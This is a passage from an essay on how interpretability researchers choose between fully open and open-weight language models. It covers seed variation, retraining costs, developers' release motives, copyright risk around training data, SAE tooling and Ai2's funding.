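Full openness helps when researchers want to compare models that differ in only a few ways. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used Pythia's checkpoints to follow circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their four tasks was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on the task.

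The circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass this on so that later heads attend to "Mary", and the last group copies "Mary" into the answer or makes "John" less likely. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, one of the copying heads took on its role after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance on the task stayed stable.

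The algorithm also stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues tested checkpoints from after the circuit had formed and measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. Larger models used mostly the same procedure, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the others had.

This result replicates from one checkpoint to the next if only the steps have to match, but not if the lists of heads must match too. Trott proposes stating which kind of match a claim is about: what a component does, where it sits, when it forms in training, how it connects to other components, or what region of the weights it occupies. What the component does must always match, and matches of the other kinds make the claim stronger and more specific.

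Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions. They tested only one model family and left out OLMo because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time. A release has to be complete to be useful for this kind of comparison.

### Training the model again with a new seed

Checkpoints from a single training run can't show what another run would have produced. Biderman and colleagues observe that most circuit research examines one model, often at one checkpoint, so nobody knows whether the same circuit would form with a different seed.

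EleutherAI built PolyPythias to study differences between training runs. A team led by Oskar van der Wal and Pietro Lesci trained nine more copies of each of five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. Each new copy has different starting weights and a different data order, so the runs show the combined effect of both.

Average test scores varied little between copies of the same size, but individual answers varied a lot. The team measured agreement on each question with Cohen's kappa,

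κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. On two science tests κ settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for random guesses among four options, this means that the two models agree on 62.5% of the questions. Two copies with nearly the same score could thus disagree on more than a third of the questions, which matters to anyone who studies why a model got a particular question right.

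Two of the ten models with 410 million parameters had their error rise sharply during training and ended with clearly lower scores than the other eight. A researcher who had trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of unknowingly studying an outlier.

Comparing seeds also shows which parts of a model's internal structure are stable. Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes. At every size, they appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Trott measured where the heads attended but didn't test their effect on the output. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also found the same large-scale internal structure in four small models with different seeds,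 but examined only one closely.

Even when two copies contain the same information, the tools built for one may fail on the other. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied an SAE trained on one 70-million-parameter Pythia to a copy with another seed. It reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess at their average would have done. McCann then looked for the rotation R that minimises

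‖X₁ − X₂R‖²

where X₁ and X₂ are the two models' activations on the same text. Once the second model's activations had been rotated in this way, the SAE worked almost as well as on the model it was trained for.

This suggests that the two models use different coordinates for much the same information, but the result comes from one researcher and very small models. McCann also reports that separately trained SAEs have closely matching decoder directions even without the rotation, which is hard to reconcile with coordinates that differ by a random rotation.

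Small models may also exaggerate the effect of the seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Only the larger models became more alike again late in training. PolyPythias can't show whether this continues in models of useful size, because EleutherAI lacked the computing power to go beyond 410 million parameters. Another group has trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture from different seeds, but hasn't made the checkpoints public.

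### What retraining costs

Ai2 has published training times for the smallest and largest Olmicro models, which give a good idea of how much compute pretraining takes. The 275-million-parameter model takes about a day on 8 Nvidia B300 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. The 2.7-billion-parameter model takes about a week on 128 B300s, or 21,504 GPU-hours.

The table shows these figures multiplied by five, to cover five seeds. The three middle rows are estimates, which assume the cost rises smoothly with model size between the two published figures.

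| Olmicro model | GPU-hours for one run | GPU-hours for five seeds | Five seeds on one 8-GPU machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 275 million | 192 | 960 | 5 days |
| 450 million | about 530 | about 2,700 | 2 weeks |
| 810 million | about 1,800 | about 9,000 | 7 weeks |
| 1.4 billion | about 5,500 | about 28,000 | 5 months |
| 2.7 billion | 21,504 | 107,520 | 18 months |

An academic group with one such machine could comfortably retrain the smallest model with five seeds, and could retrain the 810-million-parameter model if it had sole use of the machine for a couple of months. The largest would need a national computing centre or a corporate partner. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because most universities have older and slower GPUs, and the published time for the smallest model covers only pretraining on 423 billion tokens, not the two later stages, which add another 200 billion.

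Even five seeds can be too few to reveal outliers. A random choice of five from the ten PolyPythias models with 410 million parameters would include neither of the two outliers 22% of the time.

The most capable fully open models take so much computation to retrain that very few researchers who choose Olmo over Qwen for its reproducibility will ever repeat its pretraining. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about 12 times as much computation as pretraining the largest Olmicro, by the approximation C ≈ 6 · N · D. At the same efficiency, one run would need about 270,000 GPU-hours, or almost four years on a single 8-GPU machine.

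Researchers can still repeat part of the training. Mid-training uses 100 billion of the 5.27 trillion tokens the largest Olmicro was trained on, or about 2%. Starting from the last pretraining checkpoint and changing only the mid-training data takes roughly 400 GPU-hours, or two days on one machine. Five repeats would take ten days. This can test the effect of documents introduced in mid-training, but it doesn't vary the starting weights or what the model learned in pretraining.

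Another way to save compute is to train new models on fewer tokens. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 models with about 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each, followed by 10 billion tokens of long documents. The project took more than 170,000 GPU-hours, or about 6,500 per model on average.

Developers had found Llama 3 unusually easy to adapt to long inputs, but couldn't tell whether this came from its architecture or its undisclosed training data. Bertsch and colleagues trained the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 architectures on the same text in the same order. The Llama architecture still adapted far better than the other two, so the architecture was the main reason. The experiment required an open dataset and a working training recipe, but not Meta's data.

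## How developers' release decisions steer the choice

Bertsch and colleagues trained their own models partly because Meta has never published Llama 3's training text. Researchers can only choose among the models that developers release, and developers mostly consider customers, competitors and courts when deciding what to release.

### Why companies publish weights

Chinese companies use open weights to reach customers who would otherwise avoid them. Nathan Lambert, then still at Ai2, described their reasoning in an interview with Turing Post in early 2026. Wealthy American customers won't sign up for a service that sends their data to China, so, as the companies told Lambert, "our only other option is open weights". A bank that downloads Qwen can run it on its own servers without sending data to Alibaba. Lambert doubts that these companies have found a way to make much money from open weights.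 DeepSeek seems to have had a different motive at first, a fairly idealistic wish to create and share knowledge.

Nvidia has a clearer business reason for making its Nemotron models. One of its vice-presidents told Lambert that research at the frontier helps the company sell more GPUs. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, also by Lambert, cites reports that Nvidia is spending $26 billion on this effort. If many companies train and run their own models, they all need chips, whereas Nvidia would depend on a few large buyers if OpenAI and Anthropic supplied everyone.

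Meta earns most of its money from sources other than selling models, so it can afford to give away what its rivals sell. Before Meta had published its strongest model, Lambert argued that publishing it would severely slow Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue growth. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gives a political reason. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), he warned in August that everyone would be worse off if a few companies or governments controlled superintelligence. He argued earlier, as quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, that competition is so close that releasing any one model gives away no massive advantage.

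Developers also get improvements from outsiders. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how university researchers modified GPT-2 in 2022 to test a faster way of computing attention, which other developers have since widely adopted. Nvidia researchers have also shrunk a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion and a Llama model from 8 billion to 4 billion.

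Most of these motives give a company no reason to publish training data. The bank needs Qwen's weights and the code to run them, but has no use for trillions of tokens of web text. Nvidia is the exception because it wants customers to train their own models, which takes data and recipes, and it publishes more of both than any other large company.

### Why they keep the data

In the interview, Lambert called pretraining data the hardest part of a model to release legally, because developers want every text on the internet and some owners sue. Even Nvidia releases only the data it legally can.

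Two American court cases show the risk. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta for training Llama on books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors gave too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. The judge wrote that such training would often be unlawful. In the same week, the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion.

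A developer can therefore be liable for how it obtained a text even if training on that text was lawful. Publishing the dataset would help future plaintiffs prove what the developer copied. Publication also needs its own legal basis, because the right to train on a novel doesn't include the right to post it online.

A takedown has already made one fully open project harder to reproduce. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a collection that included Books3, a set of almost 200,000 pirated books. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got the site hosting Books3 to remove it. Copies still circulate, but a researcher who wants to repeat Pythia's training exactly now has to find one and decide whether using it is legal.

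A developer could instead clear the rights first or use only text with a suitable licence, as the Swiss AI Initiative did for Apertus. That costs money and excludes a lot of text that competitors use. Hosting the result also costs money. In August 2026, Hugging Face roughly tripled the storage it provides for Ai2's models and datasets to nearly two petabytes, as Ai2 (2026) announced.

Competition matters most for post-training data. Lambert told Turing Post that good released data of this kind is very rare, and that Ai2 might have to spend millions of dollars on data for some skills popular with closed labs. A company that has spent that much has a reason not to give the data to its rivals.

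Publishing post-training data could also reveal that a developer had trained on another company's model outputs. ABC News reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of such distillation and that the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that do it. Zuckerberg defends the practice. Any company that had distilled a competitor's model would have a reason to withhold its data, though no developer has given this as its reason.

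### What the EU's training summary leaves out

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including one with a free and open licence, to publish a summary of its training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains that supplied the most text, usually the top 10% by volume. They must also say whether they used licensed data, their own users' data or text generated by other models, and give the overall size of the training data in broad ranges. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

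The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights. It would have helped only a little with the dispute over Qwen and MATH-500. If Alibaba had listed a mathematics dataset or a website of competition problems, researchers would have suspected contamination sooner, but they still couldn't have searched the training data for a particular question or counted its copies.

The summary also doesn't include the text itself, the order of training or detailed proportions of the mixture. Researchers therefore can't count how often "France" occurs near "Paris", trace an answer to a document, or remove some documents and train again. At best, a list of domains helps them build a substitute corpus closer to the original, for example to train an SAE.

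### How a release becomes a research standard

A developer's release decision has a lasting effect because other people build on the release. Someone has to add support for each new architecture to interpretability libraries such as TransformerLens. Once Llama is supported, every later user of the library can study it with a few lines of code.

Companies pay for part of this support themselves. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven programs that could run the model on the day of release, including Hugging Face Transformers, which many interpretability tools build on. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#16)*, describe similar launch-day support, a social media presence and a period of free access as standard steps for Chinese labs. These efforts target programmers who build products, but interpretability researchers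 benefit too.

Hosted access has a similar effect for models that don't fit on a university's GPUs. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service based at Northeastern University, keeps large models loaded on its own machines and has hosted Llama 3.1 405B. A researcher writes an activation intervention with the NNsight library and sends it to the service, which runs it and returns the result. Researchers without a cluster have few other ways to study the largest models, so their choice among these is mostly limited to the ones such a service loads.

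Published SAEs save even more work. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs for every layer, and also transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing its input. Some transcoders span several layers, so researchers can follow a computation from one layer to the next. The release also includes tools for studying refusals and jailbreaks in the chat versions of the models.

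Google DeepMind put the total at more than 1 trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data, which is about 55 times the storage Hugging Face provides for everything Ai2 publishes.

Other groups have made smaller collections for Llama. Llama Scope, from 2024, has 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. In early 2025, Goodfire published SAEs for that model and for Llama 3.3 70B.

The Hugging Face account of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features in published SAEs, shows how attention has moved. In June 2026 the 30 most recently updated sets of tools in the account were for these models:

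| Model family | Sets of tools | Latest update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 21 | August 2024 |
| Gemma | 3 | April 2026 |
| Pythia | 3 | May 2024 |
| Llama | 1 | May 2026 |
| Qwen | 1 | August 2025 |
| Mistral | 1 | June 2024 |

The account had also just updated another organisation's set of SAEs for Qwen 3.5. Every update since the start of 2025 was for Gemma, Llama or Qwen, and none of the 30 sets was for OLMo. The list is only a rough indication, because it covers one account and the website itself offers more. But students who want to study SAE features in OLMo will probably have to train more of the tools themselves than those who pick Gemma.

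Earlier results also draw researchers to models that have already been studied. Dotsinski and colleagues began with GPT-2 and Pythia because the paper they were checking had used them. A researcher with a new method also needs published results to compare it with, and those are usually for a model that was popular two or three years earlier.

### Which models papers use

Miller and colleagues studied how researchers use downloadable models. They selected eight model families that were popular on Hugging Face and had appeared repeatedly on its leaderboard. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, then read them to see which studies could not have been done with a closed model.

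| Family | Developer | Papers reviewed | Papers that needed the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 100 | 49 |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 100 | 58 |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute | 100 | 12 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 35 | 11 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 100 | 66 |
| Qwen1.5 | Alibaba | 11 | 6 |
| Phi-3 | Microsoft | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 100 | 50 |

That makes 258 papers from 2019 to 2024, or 242 if papers listed under two families are counted once. Fine-tuning was the most common use, in 67% of them. About 27%, or roughly 70 papers, examined the models' internals, and another 27% compressed the models. Only 8% continued pretraining on new text, perhaps because that takes much more data and computing power. In the 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt them.

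Miller and colleagues support the basic case for open weights. They found that most of the studies that examined or fine-tuned a model could not have been done through a company's interface, though in some cases they couldn't tell. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for instance, accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data and didn't let users see what was changing inside the model.

The study can't show whether researchers prefer open-weight to fully open models, because none of the eight families comes with its pretraining data. Pythia and OLMo weren't in the sample. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected the kinds of research they found, especially among papers that examine model internals, and that models with documented data allow deeper study of how the data shapes behaviour. The table also doesn't rank the families by popularity, because of the cap of 100 papers.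 Qwen's figures are low mostly because the sample ends in 2024 and favours papers that have had time to collect citations. By 2026, Qwen was the most common open-weight choice in scientific papers that used a single model family.

There doesn't seem to be a good count of the models used in interpretability papers alone. The 70 papers come closest, but the sample they were drawn from excluded fully open models.

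### Who publishes their best weights now

Meta has reversed its release policy twice. It built the Llama family on open weights, but in November 2025 Lambert and Brand listed it among the companies whose priorities were unclear, and said they had heard nothing from Meta since the disappointing Llama 4. Engadget had already noted that Zuckerberg was preparing for the possibility that Meta's most advanced systems would be less open.

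On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a group of models that can run on a laptop. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them on each token. It appears to be a version of Muse Spark 1.2, the newest Muse Spark model Meta listed at the time.

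Alibaba moved in the same direction. It used to publish its smaller Qwen models but not its strongest, the "Max" models. On 3 August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max and promised to release the weights the following week (于, 2026, *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*). It released them on 12 August, and 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reports that this was the first time Alibaba had released a Max model's weights.

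Meta and Alibaba now both publish weights at or near the top of their range, but the published models differ slightly from the ones people use through the companies' own services. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it can't control what happens to downloaded weights, so a study of refusals in that model might not apply to Meta's own assistant. Alibaba's hosted Qwen3.8-Max is built on the published weights but has extra features for production use.

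Few interpretability researchers can run the large Qwen or Muse Spark Open. At one byte per parameter, the large Qwen needs 30 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Muse Spark Open needs 11. Meta says two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run Muse Spark Open. That may be enough to record activations on a few prompts, but a large experiment would be slow. Most of the models in the CSET study had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. For work at that scale, the smaller models in each family matter more than the flagship.

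While Meta was absent, Chinese companies took the lead. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4 Flash as the leading open-weight models in August. Lambert and Brand counted roughly 20 labs releasing good models in each of the US and China, but the American models tended to be smaller and have stricter licences. They considered Nvidia arguably the American leader after Llama 4. OpenAI had also released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

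Two trends could make open-weight models less useful for research even as they become more capable. Lambert writes in Interconnects that fewer developers release base models, which researchers need to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Some developers are also trying licences that give them a share of the revenue from products built on their models. These terms won't necessarily affect a university study, but they show that companies are still looking for a way to pay for open weights, and Meta's history shows how quickly a policy can change.

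### Whether Ai2 will keep pretraining

Ai2, by contrast, is clearly committed to openness, but its funding and staffing have been uncertain. In March 2026 its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down, and the chair of the board, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary". Hilf said the board had to consider whether philanthropic money was best spent on keeping up with technology giants, but he also said that work on OLMo would continue.

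By mid-May at least ten former Ai2 employees had joined Microsoft, according to GeekWire. They included Farhadi and the core of the OLMo team, among them Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld. Lambert left Ai2 soon afterwards. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert praises the institute and mentions a "rebuild", but judges that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind as they have ever been and falling further behind.

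Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on the late Paul Allen's instructions, no longer gives it a general annual budget and instead funds individual proposals. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire they expected future grants to favour practical applications over building open foundation models. The foundation said that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that its own strategy was still being developed. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were already fully funded.

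Other funding is committed for longer. In August 2025, Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia for OMAI, a five-year project to build open models for science. Its computing cluster came online in May 2026. In Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team who had returned to lead its research, named "scaled pretraining" among the plans.

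Ai2 has since acted on those plans. In October it released Olmo-core 3, which it calls a redesigned training system for large mixture-of-experts models. On 30 November it released the Olmicro models, which it had pretrained from scratch. Ai2 gives Olmicro's training times for Nvidia's B300 chips, which the new cluster uses, so it probably trained these models after many of the departures.

Ai2 is therefore still pretraining models, and OMAI gives it the resources to continue, though the scale is less clear. Olmicro took far less compute than Olmo 3 32B, so it doesn't show that the new team can produce a successor to that model. Jon Peddie Research reports that Ai2 expected the first major OMAI model about 18 months into the project, which would be around February 2027 if counted from the announcement of the award. The training system suggests that a large mixture-of-experts model is coming,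 but Ai2 hasn't promised one.

OMAI's $152 million budget limits what to expect from it. That is about 0.6% of what Nvidia is reportedly spending on its own open models, and Nvidia provides about half of OMAI's money. Lambert expects open-source AI to depend increasingly on Nvidia's funding over the next few years, so its future may depend on whether giving away models continues to help Nvidia sell chips.

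If Ai2 did stop, researchers could still turn to other developers of fully open models. Lambert names Hugging Face, the Swiss project, the group in Abu Dhabi behind K2, and Marin, a Stanford-led effort that had released a 32-billion-parameter base model by November 2025. But researchers would lose the team that has published the most complete record of how its models were trained.

### Whether researchers' choices matter to developers

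Researchers who publish on Qwen give Alibaba free testing, new methods and prestige, although it withholds the models' training data. One argument for choosing OLMo, whose training data is public, is that studying Qwen rewards Alibaba for withholding its data. If researchers studied only models with public data, the argument goes, companies would have a reason to publish more of theirs.

There is no documented case of a large company opening or withholding its data because of what researchers chose to study. The known reasons for withholding data are lawsuits, competition and cost, and a boycott by interpretability researchers would remove none of them. Nvidia began publishing much of its data while Llama and Qwen were still the usual choices for research, because that suited its business. Companies do want researchers' attention, however. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it invited people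 to share what they had built or published with the model, and presented open weights as a way to advance safety research.

The opposing view, that researchers are too few to influence anyone, is almost certainly right about Alibaba, which would not notice if an interpretability researcher switched from Qwen to OLMo. The roughly 70 papers on model internals in the CSET sample are only part of the literature, but even many times that number would be negligible beside hundreds of thousands of derivative models and billions of downloads.

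Researchers may have somewhat more influence over the release of base models and intermediate checkpoints than over the release of training data, because releasing these models doesn't require a company to republish copyrighted books. Developers still have reasons to refuse, since these releases reveal something about how the company trains its models, and base models lack the safeguards added in post-training. Nobody seems to have tested whether an organised request would work.

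Researchers' choices matter far more to Ai2, because it builds its models for research. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) says the clearest measure of its releases' value is the new science they make possible. It cites a study of bias in clinical uses of AI, another of how models reason about drug names, and one that used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased test questions can inflate apparent progress. Ai2 also built Olmicro for people who study training.

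Published studies are also natural evidence for a grant proposal, and Ai2 must now apply for money it used to receive as a general budget. It isn't known how much weight its funders give to such studies. But the National Science Foundation pays for OMAI as research infrastructure, so if few researchers were using Olmo when the grant ended, Ai2 would find that hard to explain.
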